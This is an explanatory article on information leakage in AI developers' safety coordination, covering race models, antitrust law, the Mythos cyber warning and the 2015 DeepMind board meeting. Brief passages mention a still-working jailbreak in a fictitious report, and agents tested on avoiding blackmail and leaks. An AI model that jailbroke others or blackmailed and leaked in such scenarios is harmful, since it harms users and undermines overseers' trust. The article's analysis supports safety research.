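# Safety coordination between AI developers and the leakage of strategy and capabilities

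## What can leak when AI developers meet about safety

Safety coordination between AI developers is the exchange of plans, test results and safeguards among organisations that otherwise compete to build the most capable systems. Most of it involves frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They meet directly or through an industry body, open their models to outside evaluators who may work for several developers at once, and brief governments, some of which run their own testing institutes. The purpose is to lower risks that no company can lower alone. For example, a trick that gets one company's model to help with a cyberattack may well work on a competitor's model too.

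AI developers exchange many different things when they coordinate on safety. The legal researcher Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, methods for making models behave as intended, shared computing power, common standards, and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Developers also share safety plans and roadmaps, which set out what protections they expect their next models to need and by when. Much of what they share concerns dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do serious harm, for instance by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

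When AI developers share information about safety, a competitor can use any of it for its own ends. Capability leakage is the disclosure of information that helps the recipient build a more capable system. Strategic leakage is the disclosure of information about a developer's progress, timing, resources or intentions that changes what a competitor does.

The most obvious thing that can leak is a method of training or prompting a model, which the recipient can copy. Knowing that something is possible can also be valuable. A team that knows a competitor has succeeded can stop worrying that the approach is a dead end, even if it has no idea how the competitor did it. If the recipient learns how far the sender has progressed, it can tell whether it is ahead or behind. It can use the sender's dates and resources, such as computing power ("compute"), in its own planning. And if it learns of a weakness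 in the sender's model, it can look for the same weakness in its own model or exploit it in the sender's.

Suppose that a developer called Alder sends a competitor called Birch a short evaluation report (both companies and the report are fictitious):

- The new model completed 14 of 20 tasks in a test of breaking into computer networks. The previous model completed 5.
- Testers allowed 50 attempts per task and had a second copy of the model criticise each failure.
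- The model has 3 trillion parameters.
- Planned release: 10 March.
- One jailbreak, a prompt that talks the model out of refusing harmful requests, still works.

Birch's best model completes 6 tasks. Birch learns from Alder's score that completing 14 is possible and that it is roughly a generation behind, but not how to catch up. The score has strategic value whether Birch responds by hurrying or by giving up, a question that models of technological races address. The score is more useful if Birch also has the 20 tasks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that a quantitative test for a dangerous capability can guide anyone trying to build a system that has it.

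Birch's engineers would care most about the 50 attempts and the self-criticism. These are part of elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Methods that improve a model's test results are likely to help in a product as well. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks, is useful in evaluations, and is now in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Birch could try Alder's set-up the same afternoon without training anything. Unfortunately, Birch also needs these details for safety. If it allows one attempt per task and its model completes 6 tasks, it can't tell without these details whether its model is less dangerous than Alder's or its test is weaker.

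Parameters are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, in arithmetic operations, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (chunks of text) in the training data. Alder has therefore given Birch one of the two numbers it needs to estimate the compute. Birch can also compare the model's size with its score. If Alder's previous model was just as big, the improvement came from something other than size, which narrows Birch's search for the cause.

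The release date has no technical content, but Birch can use it to bring its own launch forward, perhaps by cutting testing short. Birch can try the jailbreak on its own model and fix the flaw if it finds one. This is a coordination benefit, a reduction in risk that the exchange makes possible. However, Birch's sales staff could also use the jailbreak to show customers how easily Alder's model misbehaves.

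Alder could strike out the size and the date with almost no effect on Birch's safety work, though a government arranging tests before release would need the date. It is harder to decide whether to strike out the elicitation method.

### Where safety and capability knowledge overlap

Redaction works only if someone can tell which knowledge is about safety, and a lot of knowledge serves both safety and capabilities. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers intended this to make models do what people want. It also turned programs that only continued text into assistants that the public would pay for, and the revenue helped fund more capable models.

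People still dispute how much the technique sped up AI as a whole, since developers might have found another way to make a usable chatbot. Its inventors published it, but if they had shared it only in a safety exchange, the recipient could have used it to build a product. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance. They distinguish the worry that cooperation on such techniques may advance the frontier for everyone from the worry that it may help a laggard gain on the leader. They write about rival states, but both worries also apply to companies.

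Safety and capability overlap in benchmark scores as well as in techniques. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely results on safety benchmarks (standard tests) follow general capability. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on twelve capability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests along which the models differ most. Among the chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in test results. They then compared the ranking of models by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

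| What the benchmark tests (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Not simply echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
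| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues worried mainly about publicity, since a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Sharing such a score can also reveal how capable the model is, whether the correlation is positive or negative. A result on biological-weapons knowledge reveals the sender's progress and compute about as well as anything in the table, which is awkward because dangerous capabilities are what other developers and governments most need to know about. Results on jailbreak resistance reveal much less.

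The sample included models with half a billion parameters and others more than a hundred times larger, so the correlation is a poorer guide to two frontier models released a few months apart. Correlated scores also do not show whether a safety *technique* makes models more capable, which is the question with human feedback.

Work since then suggests a looser and less stable link, at least for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests also tended to do better at multi-step retail tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60), but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Their resistance to jailbreaks was hardly related to knowledge (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to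 −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is firm. The correlation also depended on the metric. In a test of judging whether records of agents' actions were safe, one knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with accuracy on all records, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. A developer can therefore reveal more or less about its model's general ability by choosing which figure to report.

Newer models show a similar gap. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability far more than general capability gains would predict. If that holds, competitors can share some safeguards without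 giving away much capability.

### Showing that an exchange sped up a competitor

A leak from a safety exchange does not necessarily speed up a competitor. Showing that it did requires evidence that the competitor learned the information in the exchange, acted on it, and would not have learned it soon anyway.

Evidence of where the competitor learned something might be meeting minutes, a document, or a detail so specific that it has no other likely source. A similar product released some months after a meeting proves little, because the competitor may have been working on it for a year. Evidence that the competitor acted on what it learned would be a change of plan, such as an earlier launch or a sudden order for chips. Companies seldom release the records that would show this, and executives who recount the events later have reasons to give a flattering account. The last condition is the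 easiest to skip because it concerns what would have happened under different circumstances.

Baseline leakage is what competitors would have learned anyway through hiring, papers, products, rumour or theft. It limits the head start that an exchange can give them. If Birch hears on 10 January about a launch that Alder will make public on 10 March, it gains two months at most. The head start could be much longer if Birch learns the size of Alder's model, which Alder might never publish.

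In a classic 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technological secrets reached competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes conversation as one channel. An engineer who needs unpublished know-how asks other specialists, and the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

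Leakage looks slower when measured by citations. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports typical lags between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after someone has built on an idea and published the result, so Mansfield's figures are the better guide to what a competitor knows.

Neither set of figures comes from AI companies, where secrets may well spread faster. A developer can also release several models in a year, so a leaked secret can give its recipient a useful lead even if the recipient would eventually have learned it anyway.

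### The cost of silence

A developer could avoid all of this by sharing nothing. The argument against closed-door safety research is that several teams solve the same problem separately, while outside researchers spend months on questions that some company has already settled. More seriously, a developer that lacks a competitor's safeguard goes on building stronger models without it. Felstead argues that sharing avoids redundant work, raises the minimum standard across the industry, and helps companies avoid repeating one another's accidents, and that joint tests catch blind spots peculiar to one laboratory.

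Some duplication is useful, since a result is more trustworthy when a second laboratory reproduces it. Some findings, such as a jailbreak that nobody has fixed yet, are dangerous to publish. These are good reasons to choose carefully whom to tell and when, but much weaker reasons to tell no one. They are also convenient for companies that have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A company that sells its model as the safer choice has a motive to keep its techniques to itself, and one that publishes its model's misbehaviour risks bad press that quieter competitors avoid. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a company is withholding findings out of caution or self-interest.

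A developer that shares nothing may still lose much of its lead, while its safeguards fail to reach other developers. Competitors look for capability secrets and hire people who know them, so those secrets probably leak whatever the safety teams do. Fewer people look for a competitor's safeguards. This is conjecture, because Mansfield's survey covered new products and processes in general.

### Antitrust law

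Competitors who talk to each other must also consider antitrust law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a company that delays a model on its own is unlikely to break this rule. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them regardless of the parties' intentions or whether the agreement did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead expects that most safety work, such as testing each other's models and sharing incident reports, would be legal under the rule of reason. A contract to pause development is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a restriction of output.

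Exchanging information can be unlawful even if the companies promise nothing further. Suppose Alder and Birch tell each other their prices and launch dates for the coming year. Each can then hold back a cheaper or better model, confident that the other won't soon launch a rival, and customers lose out although the two never agreed on a price. A court can treat the arrangement to swap such facts as the agreement that section 1 requires. Lawyers use the term "competitively sensitive information" for non-public facts, such as prices or product plans, that could dampen competition if rivals knew them. Felstead adds that a competitor with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer such facts without being told. Merging companies route this material through clean teams, small walled-off groups that pass on only approved summaries. AI developers have less settled practice to follow. The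 federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and private parties as well as the government can sue, so a cautious legal department may block an exchange that a court would have allowed. Various proposals would therefore exempt safety work from antitrust law.

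## The Claude Mythos warning and models of how rivals respond

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

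Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also reported flaws privately to the software's maintainers. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove what it knew in April, but an attacker can't work back from the hash to the flaw.

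The project included Google, which trains its own frontier models and is one of Anthropic's main competitors, but not OpenAI or Meta. Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, warns that this arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the partners exchange security information privately and can protect their products before excluded companies can. Singh suggests asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter, a formal view on whether a planned collaboration is legal. Access also let Google's staff see first-hand what the model could do. In principle, a partner could also train its own model on the outputs, which is known as distillation.

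### What the announcement gave away

Anthropic disclosed a good deal about its progress directly, so OpenAI could know it was behind without inferring anything from the warning. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In Anthropic's tests, it also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several popular benchmarks. The system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, describes a "striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks".

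Some smaller details were also useful to competitors. Anthropic attributed the hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which suggests to a competitor that its own next general model may acquire the same ability without special training. Anthropic also published the price partners would pay once their free use ran out, a rough clue to what the model costs to run, and said an upcoming model in its Opus line would carry new safeguards. All this is strategic leakage, but there was little capability leakage because Anthropic did not explain how it had trained the model.

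Even if Anthropic had left out the scores, the price and the plans, a competitor could have concluded from the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that Anthropic had built something unusually capable. Redaction can't prevent that inference, because evidence that a model is dangerous also shows that its developer has made progress.

Some of it was baseline leakage. Singh notes that an accidental leak from Anthropic's content management system had already revealed the model's existence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Competitors therefore had reason to expect that some developer would release a model like this, though perhaps not so soon.

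### OpenAI's response

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives verified security workers access to its models with fewer refusals. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announces the expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with extra training for security work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the new model as OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledges that "Anthropic envy" could explain the move, but also sees in it a safer pattern for releasing risky models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to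 promote Mythos*.

OpenAI launched the programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, so the sequence is less suggestive than it looks. The April post presents the expansion as preparation for OpenAI's own stronger models and does not mention Anthropic. OpenAI had probably done much of the work before the announcement, because a week is a short time in which to train a variant of a model and set up new tiers of access. However, the earlier leak may have given it more than a week's notice. Altman's remark shows that OpenAI was paying attention to the announcement, but not that it changed its plans in response.

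If the warning did lead OpenAI to speed up, it also matters what OpenAI sped up. Wider access for defenders would be close to what Anthropic was asking for, but an early training run would not. The economist Haotian Ding, whose model of such warnings is described below, argues that a researcher would have to compare a company's actions with its earlier schedules for computing and releases, and separate a push for capability from a purely defensive expansion. OpenAI has not published such schedules, so the public record can't settle whether the warning influenced it.

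### A rumour about fluid equations

OpenAI has described one case in which news of someone else's progress did change what it worked on, though the case was in mathematics and involved no safety warning. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and began its own effort that day. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, its AI agents proved that a flow can break down. The group of agents that found the proof had around 10,000 running at once. Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution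 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The rumour that someone had succeeded led OpenAI to redirect thousands of agents, even though it was inaccurate and contained no method. OpenAI later learned that it concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release.

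This meets two of the conditions for showing that a leak sped up a competitor, because OpenAI says what it heard, when it heard it, and what it did next. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the rumour. OpenAI also credits a leap in the performance of a model it had been training since 28 August, and a company with such a model would surely have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumour may have brought the work forward by only days or weeks. The response was also cheap by industry standards. Axios puts it at millions of dollars of computing, using a model that OpenAI was already training. Training a new model earlier than planned costs far more, and a competitor might want better evidence before doing so.

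### Ding's model of a safety warning

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses game theory to examine whether a warning can provoke a competitor even if it contains no benchmark scores and the competitor fully believes it. The model has two laboratories, A and B, called Alder and Birch here. Alder runs a safety evaluation that may produce verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Only Alder knows whether it has reached a technical milestone. If Alder has the evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It can't invent a danger, because others can check the evidence.

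When Alder publishes its warning, outside defenders act on it, for instance by patching software. Birch sees it too and decides whether to keep to its planned pace or make its next investment, such as a training run, sooner. Both companies lose if there is an accident.

In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger. Laboratories that have passed the milestone ("advanced" laboratories) account for 70% of the evaluations that find a danger and 10% of those that don't. A warning from Alder is therefore evidence that it has passed the milestone, even though Alder says nothing about its progress.

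Birch's extra payoff from accelerating after a warning is *v* − *c* − *h*. Here *v* is the commercial gain from moving early. It is 10 if Alder is advanced, because there is then a market that Birch could still win back, and 0 otherwise. The cost of accelerating, *c*, is 3. The confirmed danger makes haste riskier for Birch as well, which costs it a further *h* = 3. Birch thus gains 4 by chasing an advanced Alder and loses 6 by chasing one that isn't advanced. It breaks even when the probability that Alder is advanced is 60%. This is the pursuit threshold, which Ding writes as

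*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*L) / (*v*H − *v*L) = (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6,

where H marks an advanced Alder and L one that is not. Before it hears anything, Birch expects to lose 1.4 by accelerating, so it keeps to its plan.

Alder gains a benefit *b* from a warning, set here at 4. This benefit consists of the lower risk of an accident that would also hurt Alder and any outside reward for reporting. The warning also costs Alder *k* for things like independent validation, where *k* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. If Birch accelerates, Alder loses a further *K*, which is 3 if Alder is advanced and 1 if it is not, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead.

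If Birch never accelerated after warnings, Alder would publish whenever the cost was below 4, whether or not it was advanced. Warnings would then come from advanced laboratories 70% of the time, which is above the threshold, so Birch would want to accelerate. If Birch always accelerated, an advanced Alder would publish only when the cost was below 1, and a less advanced one when it was below 3. Only about 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and Birch would do better not to accelerate, so neither pattern is stable.

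The stable outcome lies between them, with Birch accelerating after 60.61% of warnings. An advanced Alder then publishes when the cost is below 2.18, and a less advanced one when it is below 3.39, so 18.18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28.28% of less advanced ones. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so Birch is indifferent between its two options.

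Ding's general formula applies when the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories, *q*, is above the threshold *u*. The probability of pursuit is then *b* divided by

*K*H + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K*H − *K*L) / (*q* − *u*),

up to a maximum of 1. With these numbers the divisor is 6.6, and 4 / 6.6 gives the 60.61%. If *q* is at or below *u*, warnings provoke no pursuit at all.

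Advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often simply because they lose more from pursuit. In the example, if the loss from publishing is 3, a less advanced laboratory warns the public and an advanced one with identical evidence does not. This is a concern if new dangers appear first in the strongest models.

Warnings still do some good on balance. Each one lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points through defenders' work, but an acceleration raises it by 4 points. Only 4.24% of all projects end in a warning, so the overall probability falls by 0.0244 percentage points from an initial 3.6%.

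### Why rewarding reports can backfire

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them or offer some legal protection to laboratories that report. In Ding's example, such incentives help up to a point, but stronger ones do harm.

| Outside reward for a warning | Benefit to the reporter (*b*) | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
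| 0 | 0.75 | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |

A higher reward leads more laboratories to publish warnings, and the increase is proportionally larger among advanced ones. If Birch behaved as before, more than 60% of warnings would now come from advanced laboratories, and Birch would gain by accelerating in response to every one. Birch therefore accelerates more often, which deters advanced laboratories from publishing until their share of warnings falls back to 60%. The government sees more reports, all accurate, from the same mix of laboratories, but doesn't see that each report is now more likely to make Birch accelerate.

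In this model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if there is no outside reward for giving them. Alder publishes only if it expects to be safer afterwards, so it won't publish if Birch's likely response would add more risk than defenders would remove. The guarantee fails if Alder gains in some other way, such as through publicity, or if pursuit endangers people whose losses Alder does not share. Altman's charge of fear-based marketing is, in these terms, a claim that Anthropic had a private reward for its warning.

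### What a confidential channel changes

Ding then gives Alder the option of telling defenders confidentially. The confidential report reaches fewer of them, so it lowers the probability of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and Alder's benefit is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced Alder gives up 0.25 by avoiding publicity, but it also avoids the risk of losing 3 if Birch pursues. The two options are equally good when the probability of pursuit is 0.25 / 3, or 8.33%.

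Pursuit after public warnings settles at exactly that rate. If Birch pursued more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel, and the remaining public warnings would come from laboratories not worth pursuing. If it pursued less often, none would switch, and Birch would again profit from pursuing every warning. Birch therefore pursues after 8.33% of public warnings, down from 60.61%, although 60% of those warnings still come from advanced laboratories.

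Accident probability now falls by 0.1593 percentage points, up from 0.0244. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the lower rate of pursuit, and the rest from more reporting. Among advanced laboratories with evidence of danger, 31.25% now tell someone, and about a third of those reports are confidential. Rewards also become safer. If the government pays the same for public and confidential reports, a public report is still worth only 0.25 more, so a larger reward does not increase pursuit.

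### Where the assumptions matter

Ding assumes that Birch never learns of a confidential report. This matters because only advanced laboratories use the confidential channel, so if a report leaked, Birch would know that Alder is advanced. After a public warning, Birch still sees a 40% chance that Alder is not advanced.

The example can be extended by giving each confidential report some chance of leaking to Birch. Every percentage point of that chance adds a point to the rate of pursuit after public warnings, because the confidential channel protects advanced laboratories less and more of them continue to warn publicly. The channel is still useful with a 10% chance of a leak, when pursuit is 18.33% and the accident probability falls by about 0.127 percentage points. With a 50% chance, the fall is about 0.028 points, hardly better than with no confidential channel. Project Glasswing would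 not count as confidential in Ding's sense even without the public announcement, because Google was a recipient.

Ding also assumes that a warning contains no other information, which was plainly not true of the Mythos warning. If reliable benchmark scores accompanied every warning in the example, Birch would chase every advanced laboratory that published and no others. Only 8.33% of advanced laboratories with evidence would publish it. Yet the accident probability would fall by about 0.048 points, twice as much as with warnings alone, because the less advanced laboratories could warn without being chased. So it isn't obvious that a developer should remove the scores from a warning, though these numbers are invented and the conclusion could differ with others.

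The model has only one competitor. Ding relaxes this a little by letting Birch's cost of accelerating vary in a way that Alder can't observe. A higher reward then slightly raises the share of advanced laboratories among those that warn, instead of leaving it fixed, but it still produces more warnings and more pursuit. Anthropic faces several competitors, and they watch one another. If OpenAI accelerated, that might provoke Google even if the original warning had not. A confidential channel would have to stay hidden from all of them.

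The result reverses if Alder's lead is too large to catch. Birch then gains less from investing early when Alder is advanced, so evidence of Alder's progress discourages it from doing so. Advanced laboratories no longer have a special reason to keep quiet, and may warn more readily than others because a warning deters rivals from pursuing them. It is hard to say whether Anthropic's lead was this large. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the British institute's tests and was the first model to complete the harder of its two simulated networks. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April and followed it with a cybersecurity version on 7 May, which suggests it did not consider Anthropic's lead too large to catch.

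### Whether it is safer to know a rival's progress

In Ding's model, Alder decides what Birch learns. Older models fix what everyone knows in advance and are used to compare how dangerous different states of knowledge are. The first was *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score always wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety.

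Two numbers, μ and enmity, describe the race. If μ is high, capability determines who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI first, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

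| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

People often cite the paper for the claim that knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous. The formulas support this only under certain conditions. Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case, but companies that test their own models can hardly be ignorant of their own capability, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. At the maximum enmity of 1, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if μ is above 1, and makes no difference if μ is 1 or less. At an enmity of 0.5, with two teams, it is safer if μ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous above that.

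This is because different teams cut corners in the two cases. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong they both are. As μ grows, both teams become very unlikely to be weak, but close races remain fairly common.

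Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and the leader wins only with some probability. A number *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead is worth. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

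e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)).

At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning the race. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the leader is certain to win, as in the older model.

With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, if *m* is below 6, the race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities. If *m* is above 6, it is safer when each knows only its own. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover a narrow one cut corners to win. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning even in a close race, so the first effect outweighs the second.

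The crossover at 6 is specific to those values of μ and enmity. For a race that the leader always wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge is more dangerous if μ exceeds [(η + 1)³ + η²] / 3η, where η is enmity. At an enmity of 1, this means a μ above 3. Public knowledge can also be more dangerous below this threshold, as the first row of the table above shows at a μ of 2. A race between states that don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than a race between states that know only their own.

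Their historical examples illustrate how secrecy can hurt. In the late 1950s the United States overestimated the Soviet stock of long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was behind in a fairly close race. The United States put its first satellite into orbit four months later. The examples fit the model, but there have been so many arms races that one can be found to fit most theories.

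Decisiveness matters a lot for AI developers, but nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high values with established fields where progress is fast and predictable, and low values with early research. Someone who thinks that more computing power reliably produces a better model should therefore worry more about telling a close competitor how far along a project is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave agreements between the racers out of their model, which is a serious omission here because enabling agreements is one of the main reasons to share information.

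*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) fills part of that gap by modeling two firms that advance a technology that may destroy them both. Either firm can stop permanently, and once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes. But when firms have only moderate trust in each other, finding out faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, even though both would otherwise have stopped immediately.

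The content of what a firm learns about its rival matters as much as the amount. Birch has a reason to hurry if it learns that Alder is just ahead, but a reason to stop if it learns that Alder has stopped. One inspection might reveal both. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that firms have more difficulty keeping to a safe pace if their internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until deployment. Some of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos for several weeks before 7 April, while companies outside the project had little information beyond a leak. By announcing a model it did not intend to release, Anthropic gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but also the kind of information that an agreement to slow down would need.

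## The 2015 DeepMind ethics board meeting and the founding of OpenAI

In August 2015 DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before, held the first meeting of a board to oversee the safety of its work. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. Four months later they were backing a new competitor called OpenAI, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, believed they had used the meeting against him. But Musk had been discussing the new laboratory since May, so the meeting isn't a clear example of a leak from a safety exchange.

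### The board that Google promised

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, and agreed to set up an ethics board. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Demis Hassabis was still working on it some months after the sale, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

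Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy the company, he and a friend tried to raise enough money to stop the deal. He told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. Page nevertheless agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member, which appears to be the ethics board.

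### Accounts of the meeting

The board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Isaacson writes that Page, Hassabis, Hoffman, Google chairman Eric Schmidt and "a few others" attended, and that the board never met again. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) also says that Musk and Hoffman attended. No minutes or slides seem to be public.

The two books disagree about the date. Mallaby gives August 2015. Isaacson gives no date, but he describes the meeting before he describes Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015 and Musk's approach to Sam Altman, with whom Musk founded OpenAI. The order matters because the meeting could have given Musk the idea of a rival laboratory only if it took place in the spring. August seems more likely, because Mallaby had unusual access to DeepMind for a book about the company, while Isaacson covers these years in a few paragraphs and may have arranged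 events by theme.

The published description of what the guests heard is very short. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that DeepMind invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they listened to its plans and "then used what they had heard to double-cross him". The passage describes why Hassabis was angry, so it is good evidence of what he believed but much weaker evidence of what Musk and Hoffman did. It also doesn't specify what kind of plans they heard, which matters because a research schedule would have been useful to a competitor, but a proposal for how the board should work would not.

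According to Isaacson, Musk dismissed the council as a sham. This is also the judgement of one participant, who had his own quarrel with Google.

### The emails of 2015

Musk later sued OpenAI and Altman, and the litigation made many of their early emails public. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the researchers would earn start-up-level pay. He thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join.

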